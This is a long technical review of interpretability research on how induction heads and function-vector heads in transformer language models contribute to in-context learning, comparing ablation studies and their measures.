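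In attention-only models, this procedure has a simple mathematical meaning. Apart from a final rescaling, the logits at position $i$ are a sum:

$$\text{logits}_i = \text{direct}(x_i) + \sum_h c_h(i)$$

The direct term depends only on the current token $x_i$, so it can't carry information from earlier text. All in-context learning must therefore come from the heads' contributions $c_h(i)$. If the attention patterns are held fixed, removing a head subtracts every term that includes it and leaves the others unchanged.

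Induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Measuring this repeatedly during training matters because, as Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head only in the finished model can't show that its formation caused the ability.

In two-layer attention-only models, few mechanisms other than induction heads could explain the improvement in in-context learning. The main alternative is simple copying heads, but one-layer models also have those and don't show the improvement.

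Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, which can happen even when the model gets worse at both positions. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 at the 50th token but only by 0.1 at the 500th, where the model can often find the answer in the context instead (made-up numbers again). The token-loss difference then grows by 0.2.

The researchers also found exceptions they could not explain. Late in training, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head that was not an induction head, yet removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others.

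### Why MLP layers make ablations harder to read

In models with MLP layers, the heads' effects don't simply add up, because the MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to the heads' outputs. The effect of removing a head then depends on what else is in the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head that does nothing useful for in-context learning could still shift the input to an MLP layer enough to disrupt neurons that do. Or an MLP layer might use information from two heads but work reasonably well with one, so removing either head alone would make both look unimportant. They therefore consider the ablations conclusive evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but only suggestive evidence that these heads are the main mechanism.

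*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measures how removing the top induction head affects performance on a copying task in eight small open models. In three models, removing it had a significantly larger effect than removing random heads, but in the GPT-2 models the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the whole MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, for example, the copying score changed by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head.

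Removing a whole layer is a much cruder intervention than removing one head and could damage many things that copying relies on, so these numbers aren't evidence that the MLP layer does more of the copying. But they show that a head isn't necessarily solely responsible for the behaviour just because removing it has a large effect.

### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models, partly because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than model size. Their case for large models relies heavily on how similar those models look to small ones. Every model with more than one layer went through a phase change, formed induction heads and ended with about the same token-loss difference. They doubt that a different mechanism took over at some size, because none of their measurements showed it.

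Later work supports part of this. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts when induction heads emerge in models up to 7 billion parameters without using model size. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, also reported likely induction heads in the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo model families. Induction heads clearly form in larger models, but that doesn't establish that they produce the same share of in-context learning there.

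Larger models have more heads, so they have more room for circuits that don't fit in small models. Olsson and colleagues think the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis is that, above some size, other circuits that combine heads across layers might form during the same phase change and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer, where their output goes straight into the prediction, but in the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most formed in the first half of the network, so many later layers could transform their output. Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads that attended to the token that induction would predict and then made it less likely.

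The constant token-loss difference is the hardest part of the argument to interpret. Loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, both in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, and this difference barely changed after the phase change. This could mean that the same mechanism was at work throughout, but both losses fall as a model improves. A drop from 4.0 to 3.6 gives the same difference as a drop from 2.5 to 2.1 (made-up numbers). The second drop is probably harder to achieve, because the model can already predict the easy tokens without much context, and it may depend on mechanisms that had not formed when the losses were higher.

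The large models predicted better at every position. Most of their advantage over small models appeared within the first ten tokens of a text, so a measure that starts at the 50th token leaves it out. Few-shot accuracy generally improves with model size, so a measure that gives a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model the same score must miss much of what makes large models good at tasks.

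The small models were also trained only briefly. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the phase change comes perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through a large model's training, which implies a total of roughly 250 billion tokens. The small models stopped at about 10 billion, or 4% of that. Ablations up to that point can't rule out a later change of mechanism, and the researchers accept that their case is stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

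Later ablations in larger models support the hypothesis when in-context learning is measured by token-loss difference, but count against it when the measure is few-shot performance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 3-billion-parameter models, removing induction heads damaged the token-loss difference more, while removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more. For copying to explain few-shot tasks as well, induction heads would have to do more than repeat exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues found some in their 13-billion-parameter model that also helped to translate sentences and match categories.

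## How approximate matching extends copying to harder tasks

The copying circuit described so far works only when a token repeats exactly, as when "cat" appears twice. Olsson and colleagues argue that some heads in large models follow a looser rule, in which they find something similar earlier in the text and predict a continuation similar to what followed it. These heads complete $[A^*][B^*] \dots [A]$ with $[B]$, where $A^*$ is similar to $A$, and $B^*$ to $B$, in the model's internal representation. Exact induction, which completes $[A][B] \dots [A]$ with $[B]$, is the special case where $A^* = A$ and $B^* = B$.

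The attention formula allows approximate matching without any change. The score between a query and a key is a dot product, so it can be high, low or anything in between. If the vectors for "June" and "July" share a large component that encodes "month", a query from "July" will score fairly high against a key that records "June".

Write $c_i$ for the model's representation of the current context, $c_j$ for its representation of the context just before an earlier position $j$, and $v_j$ for what the head copies from position $j$. The head's output is then

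$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j} \frac{e^{s(c_i,\,c_j)}}{\sum_m e^{s(c_i,\,c_m)}}\; v_j$$

where $s$ measures similarity. This is an average of what came next on earlier occasions, and the most similar occasions count most. That makes the head a soft version of the nearest-neighbour algorithm to which Olsson and colleagues compare it. The prompt is its store of cases, so it can use a new example as soon as the example appears there.

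Some attention heads come close to literal nearest-neighbour prediction. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-2 received prompts of 80 labelled points and had to predict a point's label from its nearest neighbour. GPT-2's own weights were frozen, so its heads could not adapt to the task. In repeated runs, 8 to 10 heads still put more than half of their attention, on average, on the label of the most similar earlier point. This is good evidence that attention heads can act as nearest-neighbour predictors, but they may not do so on ordinary text, which may not require it as this task did.

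### Three heads from a 13-billion-parameter model

For language, Olsson and colleagues offer three heads from their 40-layer model:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Category matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

All three heads pass the behavioural test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens. When the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* was followed by a repeat of its first few sentences, the literal copying head promoted names such as "Dursley", the phrase "a small son", and then the repeated sentences in full.

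The translation head's prompt contained the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen", followed by French and German versions. At each point in a translation, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. After "Das ist der größte", for example, the matching English context is "This is the largest", and the next word is "temple". The head's attention moved through the earlier sentence roughly in order, except where the languages order their words differently.

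But the German word is "Tempel", which doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so promoting the token "temple" would give the wrong answer. This may be why the head's copying score is so low. Olsson and colleagues found that its direct effect on the logits favoured the correct translation overall, but not at every word. They guess that later layers process its output further, and the head is in layer 7 of 40, so many layers follow it. Later researchers have described concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning instead of a token.

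To study the category-matching head, the researchers invented a task. Each line of the prompt names a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and ends with a number that depends on the combination: 0 for month and animal, 1 for month and fruit, 2 for colour and animal, 3 for colour and fruit. One line begins "October cherry", so its label should be 1. Matching exact words would not produce this answer, because the earlier line with "October" has the label 0 and the earlier line with "cherry" has the label 3:

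| Earlier line | Label | Categories in common with "October cherry" | Illustrative attention to all lines with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| June grape | 1 | month and fruit | 64% |
| October monkey | 0 | month | 16% |
| blue cherry | 3 | fruit | 16% |
| purple snake | 2 | none | 4% |

The values in the last column are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that each label has appeared equally often and that each shared category adds 1.4 to the attention score.

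On a range of similar prompts, the real head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Spreading attention evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% there, and matching only the animal or fruit would put about 50% there, so the head seems to use both categories. It doesn't need a strict rule such as "month and fruit", though. Adding up partial similarities, as in the table, gives nearly the same figure, and the correct label still gets by far the largest boost.

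These are selected examples from one model, and Olsson and colleagues call them anecdotal. They say they found many induction heads that can translate, but they don't report what share of induction heads do anything similar. They also can't say whether the model would translate worse without this head, because they didn't ablate it. They conclude only that the examples make it plausible that induction heads explain a large part of in-context learning.

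### Partial matches as statistical smoothing

Partial matches draw attention away from the right answer in the category task, but in other settings they are useful evidence. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the last $k$ tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, so a model could estimate them only from the sequence itself.

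The obvious way to predict the next token is to find every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ tokens and count what came next. Classical n-gram language models work this way, but long contexts, though informative, rarely repeat. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing (1980) addresses this by mixing predictions from long contexts with those from shorter ones, which are less specific but occur more often.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a two-layer induction circuit can do something very similar. In their construction, $k$ heads in the first layer record the preceding $k$ tokens at each position. A single head in the second layer then compares the current context with each earlier one and gives position $j$ a weight of

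$$w_j \propto e^{\beta m_j}$$

where $m_j$ is the number of tokens that agree and $\beta$ is the amount that each agreement adds to the attention score. If $\beta$ is very large, complete matches get nearly all the attention, and the head just counts. At moderate values, partial matches contribute as well.

The prompt "cat sat mat cat" is an example with $k = 1$. With a match score of 5, the induction head put 98% of its attention on "sat". If the match score is only 1, this falls to

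$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 3e^0} = \frac{2.72}{5.72} \approx 0.48$$

and the other three positions get about 17% each. Since two of them hold "cat", the head now copies 48% "sat", 35% "cat" and 17% "mat". (D'Angelo and colleagues' own construction leaves out the first position, which has no context before it, and the match would then get about 58%.)

A mixture of two simple predictors gives the same numbers. The first always predicts "sat", the word that followed "cat" earlier. The second predicts each word as often as it occurs in the prompt, regardless of the current token, so it predicts "cat" half the time and "sat" and "mat" a quarter each. With weights of 30% on the first and 70% on the second, the probability of "sat" is $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.25 \approx 0.48$. With a match score of 5, the weights would be about 97% and 3%.

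The induction circuit's mixing weights depend on the prompt, whereas Jelinek-Mercer smoothing uses the same weights for every text. The more often the full context has occurred, the more weight the circuit gives to predictions based on it. If the full context has never occurred, the circuit uses shorter contexts without needing a separate rule. Unlike the classical method, it can also use a match on an older token when the more recent one differs. A start token at the beginning of the prompt allows another kind of smoothing, since giving it a fixed share of attention works like adding the same small count to every possible next token.

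The trained models behaved as the theory predicts. In experiments with a vocabulary of five tokens and $k = 2$, even a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP learned to spread its attention over complete and partial matches. This improved its predictions when contexts with the same last token tended to have similar continuations.

In an earlier paper, *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on strings from randomly generated formal languages, with a new language in each prompt. They found n-gram heads, which are induction heads that match several preceding tokens. The transformers' predictions closely resembled those of smoothed n-gram models. When the researchers built such heads into 340-million-parameter models and tested them on ordinary text, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) fell by up to 6.7%, or about 0.07 nats of loss.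 Matching longer contexts is therefore useful for real language too, although the experiment doesn't show that large models learn to do it on their own.

D'Angelo and colleagues' theory does not fully explain the translation head. In their theory, a partial match means that some of the tokens are identical, so "June" and "July" would be a mismatch. The theory explains how a head can weigh better and worse matches, but not how a model comes to treat two different words as similar. The proofs also cover only two-layer models and artificial sequences.

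### Hierarchy, recall order and deduction

Matching on more context helps when the same token has had several different successors. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions both San Antonio, where the writer saw the Alamo, and San Francisco. The text ends mid-sentence, saying that seeing the Alamo made the writer realise how much they liked "San". A head that matches only "San" would promote "Antonio" and "Francisco" equally. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, an early-layer induction head did roughly that, while a later-layer one attended more to "Antonio". Tests on 32 prompts of this kind gave the same result.

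Their main experiment used random tokens so the models couldn't rely on knowledge of cities. They took eight tokens, arranged them in four orders, and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence. To predict the next token, a model had to work out which order it was currently in. A harder version grouped the orders into larger repeating blocks. The models learned both versions from the prompt alone. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

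Recalling a list in order poses a similar problem. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used lists of 14 letters drawn from 25. Each prompt contained nine lists, each followed by a copy, and then a tenth list for the model to copy. On average, a letter in the tenth list also occurs in about five of the earlier lists, usually with a different letter after it, so matching only one letter would often lead to the wrong position.

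Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still moved on to the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability was 0.00 after removing the top-scoring heads and 1.00 after removing random ones.

The contrast is less clear at other settings. Llama scored 0.12 with 100 induction heads removed and 0.21 with 100 random heads removed, so removing almost any 100 heads severely damages recall. In the base version of Llama, which lacks instruction training, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. The Mistral and Gemma models never reliably learned the task, so the recall results come from only two model families.

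Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, examined a task that looks even less like copying. Each prompt gives five rules in random order, such as C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F and D>E, and asks whether F follows from A. In training, the correct answers included each step (A>B, B>C and so on) before the verdict. A model with two layers, one head per layer and no MLP layers trained on 3,072 of the roughly 469 billion possible examples and learned to solve new problems with about 100% accuracy.

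Each step in the answer is a lookup. After the model writes "A>", the second-layer head finds the rule that starts with A and copies its conclusion, B. Another lookup then finds the rule that starts with B. On average, the head put 99.2% of its attention on the correct position when completing a rule and 99.8% when finding the next one. The matching here is exact, and the lookups add up to deduction because the model writes down each result for the next lookup to use.

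That solution was hard to learn, and only about 20% of training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data. Maltoni and Ferrara analysed models from the successful runs. When trained without written-out steps, even a larger model given 150,000 examples memorised the examples and did little better than guessing on new problems. On an earlier version of the dataset, a small model got the right answers without writing out steps, but it had no induction heads. It had learned to count the distinct letters in the prompt, because problems with a broken chain always contained one more distinct letter. The researchers caution that a small model's solution doesn't show how large pretrained models reason.

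The contrast between output and mechanism is greatest in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once according to the states of nearby cells. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1 and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so a rule is just a list of outcomes for the eight possible patterns. One of these rules, Rule 110, can in principle carry out any computation.

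In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to continue cellular automata without being given the rule. The models did this almost perfectly for Rule 110, which was not in the training data. The first layer gathers the states of the relevant neighbours, which may be far apart when the grid is written as a single line of tokens. The second layer then finds earlier cells that had the same neighbourhood and predicts what those cells became. Each new cell comes from a lookup among eight patterns, even when the resulting picture looks intricate. The lookup is reliable only if the pattern has already occurred in the prompt.

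### Where the similarity comes from

The main objection to this account is that a simple head doesn't imply a simple computation. A lookup gives good answers only if the right things count as similar, and earlier layers may need a lot of computation to ensure that. For "October cherry", they have to represent "October" as a month and "cherry" as a fruit, and bring both facts to the colon, where the head forms its query. They have to do the same for every earlier line so that the keys contain the right information. The earlier layers have therefore solved much of the problem before the head compares the query with the keys.

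Olsson and colleagues ask why the same head can both copy random tokens and match abstract patterns, and suggest two explanations. The head may always apply the general rule, which produces exact copying when the text repeats. Or it may copy literally when its input is close to the raw tokens, and match abstractly when its input is something earlier layers have computed, such as a shared representation of an English word and its French equivalent. They could not reverse-engineer the heads in their large models to find out.

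The nearest-neighbour description explains almost nothing if the earlier layers do all the interesting computation. Suppose they worked out the answer to every question and gave similar vectors to all contexts with the same answer. A nearest-neighbour lookup would then always succeed. "Find something similar" is therefore a testable explanation only with an independent definition of similarity. D'Angelo and colleagues define it as the number of tokens that agree, but Olsson and colleagues have no such definition for the translation head.

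An experiment by Saanum and colleagues provides direct evidence that an induction head can depend on an earlier head to choose between a token's possible successors. They searched for heads whose output indicated whether the current run of tokens was in the same order as the previous run, and called them context-matching heads. When they removed one of these from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current token before, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick the ones from the right context.

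That earlier head attends to the token just before the current one, like the previous-token head in the basic copying circuit. Removing it did not completely stop the induction head from finding successors, as it should have if the earlier head supplied only that token's identity. Saanum and colleagues suggest that several such heads, in successive layers, pass along information from further back in the text. Removing all the context-matching heads sharply reduced prediction accuracy, while removing the same number of other heads reduced it much less.

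The induction head is still needed despite this objection. The labels 0 to 3 in the category task are arbitrary, so a model couldn't work out from its knowledge of months and fruit that "October cherry" should get a 1, and some component has to retrieve the label from the prompt. The same is true of Saanum and colleagues' random tokens, where the smaller models fell to chance without their induction heads. Barez and colleagues similarly describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex but still based on retrieving tokens from context after a repeated pattern. Retrieval's share of the computation probably depends on the task. It could be nearly all of it when a random string repeats, and rather little when the match is between sentences in different languages or between abstract roles, as with symbolic induction heads.

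## The case that task-encoding heads drive few-shot learning

When a prompt lists other countries with their capitals and ends in "Egypt:", a model can't produce "Cairo" by copying, because the word isn't in the prompt. One explanation is that certain heads read the examples and write a representation of the task into the residual stream, and later layers carry out that task on "Egypt".

Todd and colleagues found evidence for this, starting with a test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave the model many prompts containing pairs of opposites and averaged the residual stream at the last token, after layer 12. When they added this average to the residual stream for a new word with no examples, the model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time, so the average carried some information about the task. But it also contained everything else at that position, so they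 then looked for the heads responsible.

### How to find a function vector

Take the task of naming capitals. The procedure begins with a set $P_t$ of prompts that each contain ten correct country-capital pairs and end with a new country. For each head $h$, the researchers average its output $a_h$ at the last token over these prompts:

$$\bar{a}_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

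The prompts end with different countries, so the average can't hold any one answer. It can only hold what the prompts have in common.

The researchers then shuffle the capitals, so that a prompt might pair France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris. The model can no longer work out the relationship from these examples. While it processes a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, they replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measure how far the right answer $y$ recovers:

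$$F_h = f\big(\tilde{p} \mid a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. If replacing the head's activation with the averaged one (a form of activation patching) raises the probability of "Cairo" from 10% to 25% (made-up numbers), the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. Its overall function-vector score is the average over many prompts and tasks.

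In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues took the 10 highest-scoring heads out of 448 and added up their averages for a task. The sum is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

They tested it on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French, by adding it about a third of the way through the network:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
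|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages cover only questions the model had answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Accuracy with shuffled examples starts well above zero, probably because even wrongly paired capitals show that the answer should be a capital.

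Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reached a similar result in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* without singling out any heads. They took the entire residual stream vector from a middle layer while the model read the examples followed by a dummy question, such as the colour of a plum. This kept the answer to the real question out of the vector. They then inserted the vector into a run that contained only the real question, about corn. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this preserved 80 to 90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy. With neither the examples nor the vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

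Other tests inserted a vector for a different task from the one the examples showed. In one, the examples paired letters with the next letter of the alphabet, while the vector came from prompts that capitalized letters. The model produced the capital letter 77% of the time, and in two similar conflicts it followed the vector 78% and 95% of the time. If later heads were still copying heavily from the examples, the model should have performed the prompt's task more often. But replacing the whole vector at that position is a drastic intervention, and the tests used only single-token answers.

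### Instructions and answers

A function vector affects the output less directly than an induction head, which raises the logit of a token it attends to. Todd and colleagues added the vector at different layers and found that it worked in the early and middle layers, but that its effect dropped sharply in the late ones. If the vector simply raised the logits of certain words, it should work at least as well near the output, where fewer layers can interfere with it. The drop suggests that the vector's effect depends on processing by later layers.

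The vector could still be mostly a list of likely answers. Converted directly into token probabilities, the vector for capitals gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the vector for opposites gives words like "lesser" and "negate". To test this, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that matched the original's 100 most probable tokens. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on opposites fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the new one. Accuracy on capitals fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so a list of plausible answers may explain much of the effect for that task.

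The vectors also work outside the format they came from. When GPT-J was given a sentence such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it continued with the opposite of the word in 0.3% of cases without the vector for opposites and 67.7% with it. Some vectors can also be combined by adding and subtracting them. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector made GPT-J name the last country's capital with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when it had ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translation into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% with ten examples.

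The vector seems to be less abstract than a definition of the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds almost no overlap between the top 20 heads that drive task performance and the top 20 that represent a concept the same way in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that such a vector acts like a single representative example, formed by combining the examples in the prompt. If so, function vectors are closer to approximate matching than the word "instruction" implies.

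The two kinds of head also have similar attention patterns. Todd and colleagues' top heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as the capitals after earlier colons, which is where an induction head would attend from the final colon. But not all of them keep this pattern on other repeated text. Classification is harder still because many function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a large overlap between function-vector heads and symbolic induction heads.

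### Ablations that point to induction heads

A vector can be enough to make a model perform a task even if the model does not normally rely on it. Researchers therefore test what few-shot learning depends on by removing heads and measuring accuracy.

Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages from unrelated text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

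Their main tasks use invented patterns, so that knowledge from training is of little help. In one, the label is "Foo" if four letters repeat in pairs, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they are random. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. For the word pairs, no example contains a word from the question, which means that exact matching on those words can't work. Guessing gives 50%. With ten examples, accuracy was as follows:

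| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% induction removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% induction removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

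The largest drop at the 1% level, 31.6 percentage points in the first row, came from removing only about 10 of Llama's 1,024 heads. Removing 3% caused drops of up to 39.8 points. The heads also mattered in ordinary language tasks. When Llama had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut the benefit it got from ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads.

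Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to whatever had followed similar tokens earlier. For the letter tasks, this applied to labels, colons and line breaks. Blocking this pattern in Llama's top 3% of induction heads reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 58.7%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. In InternLM2, it reduced accuracy to 61.2%, lower than removal did.

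This experiment rules out the possibility that the heads matter only for some unrelated function, but it doesn't show that they copy. Function-vector heads also read the labels in the examples, so blocking attention to labels would disable those heads too.

Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out contributions from other mechanisms. Their tasks also favour copying, because both possible answers, "Foo" and "Bar", appear in the prompt. A head can copy either one, although it still has to select between them.

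### Ablations that point to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt measured both scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 (7B). They calculated function-vector scores on one set of tasks and tested ablations on 19 other tasks. Each test prompt had ten examples.

They defined the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function-vector heads. In seven models no head belonged to both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still related. In most models, the average function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the average induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers.

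When Yin and Steinhardt removed the highest-scoring heads of each type, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing the two types became more similar, but the two sets of heads also overlapped more.

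To separate the effects, the researchers removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. When they instead removed function-vector heads and kept the top 2% of induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply. They conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, and that earlier studies credited induction heads with an effect that came from heads with both properties.

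The conclusion applies less well to the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, where the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Şahin and colleagues also found function-vector heads causally important for abstractive tasks, so the evidence that these heads matter comes from more than one set of models.

### Different measures and different tasks

Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason for the apparent conflict with earlier work. In their models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank with size. For few-shot accuracy, the order was reversed. (In models below 160 million parameters, neither had much more effect on token-loss difference than random removal. That is hard to square with the large effects that Olsson and colleagues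 found in even smaller models, but their ablation procedure was different.)

The October 2026 study by Kapl and colleagues shows why token-loss difference reflects the effect of removing induction heads more than that of removing function-vector heads. They removed 9% of heads from models built to a 3-billion-parameter design and measured how much the loss rose at each position. The increase from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. Token-loss difference is the difference between the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, so an equal increase at both positions cancels out.

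The two measures can even move in opposite directions. As Kapl and colleagues' models trained, few-shot performance improved, but token-loss difference declined because the models' predictions improved more for early tokens than for later ones.

This explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, but not the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. Their choice of tasks is a more likely explanation. Only three of the 19 tasks that Kapl and colleagues used to repeat the comparison are extractive by Yin and Steinhardt's classification: choosing the first of five items, telling animals from objects, and finding an organisation's name. An average over all 19 tasks therefore mostly reflects abstractive ones. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, by contrast, the right label appears in the prompt and can be copied. Induction heads could be essential for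 copying labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" but nearly irrelevant for abstractive answers such as "Cairo".

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, propose a more specific role for induction heads in classification. They distinguish recognising which labels are possible from choosing the right one. When they removed the 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B that wrote most strongly in the direction of the possible labels, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20% across seven datasets. Removing the heads that favoured the correct label over the others reduced accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Removing induction heads had an effect similar to removing the heads that recognise possible labels, and these two groups overlapped considerably.

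On this account, induction heads mainly make the model answer with one of the permitted labels, such as "positive" or "negative", and other heads choose between them. This can't directly explain Crosbie and Shutova's result, because they compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so an answer outside the set was impossible. A head that raised "Foo" and "Bar" by the same amount would not change their score. In their tasks, the removed heads must have helped choose between the labels, either directly or through later layers.

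### Whether to spare the shared heads

Yin and Steinhardt's strongest result depends on leaving the top function-vector heads untouched when they remove induction heads. Whether this is fair depends on why those heads matter.

The control matters because removing a head that both copies tokens and encodes tasks eliminates both functions, and an experimenter who ranked heads only by prefix matching would attribute the whole loss to copying. The reverse ablation adds support, because removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy even with the top induction heads intact. But it shows only that induction heads are not enough on their own, since a task could require both kinds of head.

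The control could also exempt from removal exactly the induction heads that matter. A head might find earlier examples similar to "October cherry" and copy their label, while also writing something about the general task. The task information could give the head a high function-vector score, so the experimenter would spare it. Its copying would then not be counted as a contribution of induction, however much the model relied on it. A head that only copied would be less likely to be spared, because averaging its output over questions with different answers would blur the copied labels together.

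This probably matters mostly when researchers remove many heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, while a function-vector head at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction ranks roughly 50th to 100th. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore remove many function-vector heads, but removing the top 1% would remove few. In the seven models with no overlap, sparing the function-vector heads makes no difference until researchers ablate more than 2% of heads.

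Crosbie and Shutova's largest drop at the 1% level came from ablating only about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B. If that model is like the ones Yin and Steinhardt studied, few of those heads were also top function-vector heads, so the overlap probably doesn't explain most of the loss. One or two shared heads could still have caused most of it, and neither study reports function-vector scores for Llama-3-8B.

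The way researchers select heads also favors function vectors. A head gets a high function-vector score by improving answers to few-shot prompts, whereas it gets a high prefix-matching score by attending to the right place in a random sequence, whether or not this helps with any task. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, which prevents the simplest form of circularity. Still, heads chosen for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks are more likely to matter on another.

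A small effect from removing induction heads is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use induction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a model's five strongest induction heads reduced its benefit from repeated text, a measure of copying, by between 3.6% and 63.7%. The loss was smallest in GPT-2-large, where other heads compensated. Five is under 1% of that model's heads, and Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20%, so their ablations should leave much less room for compensation. But without a test of copying after each ablation, it is hard to know how much induction remains.

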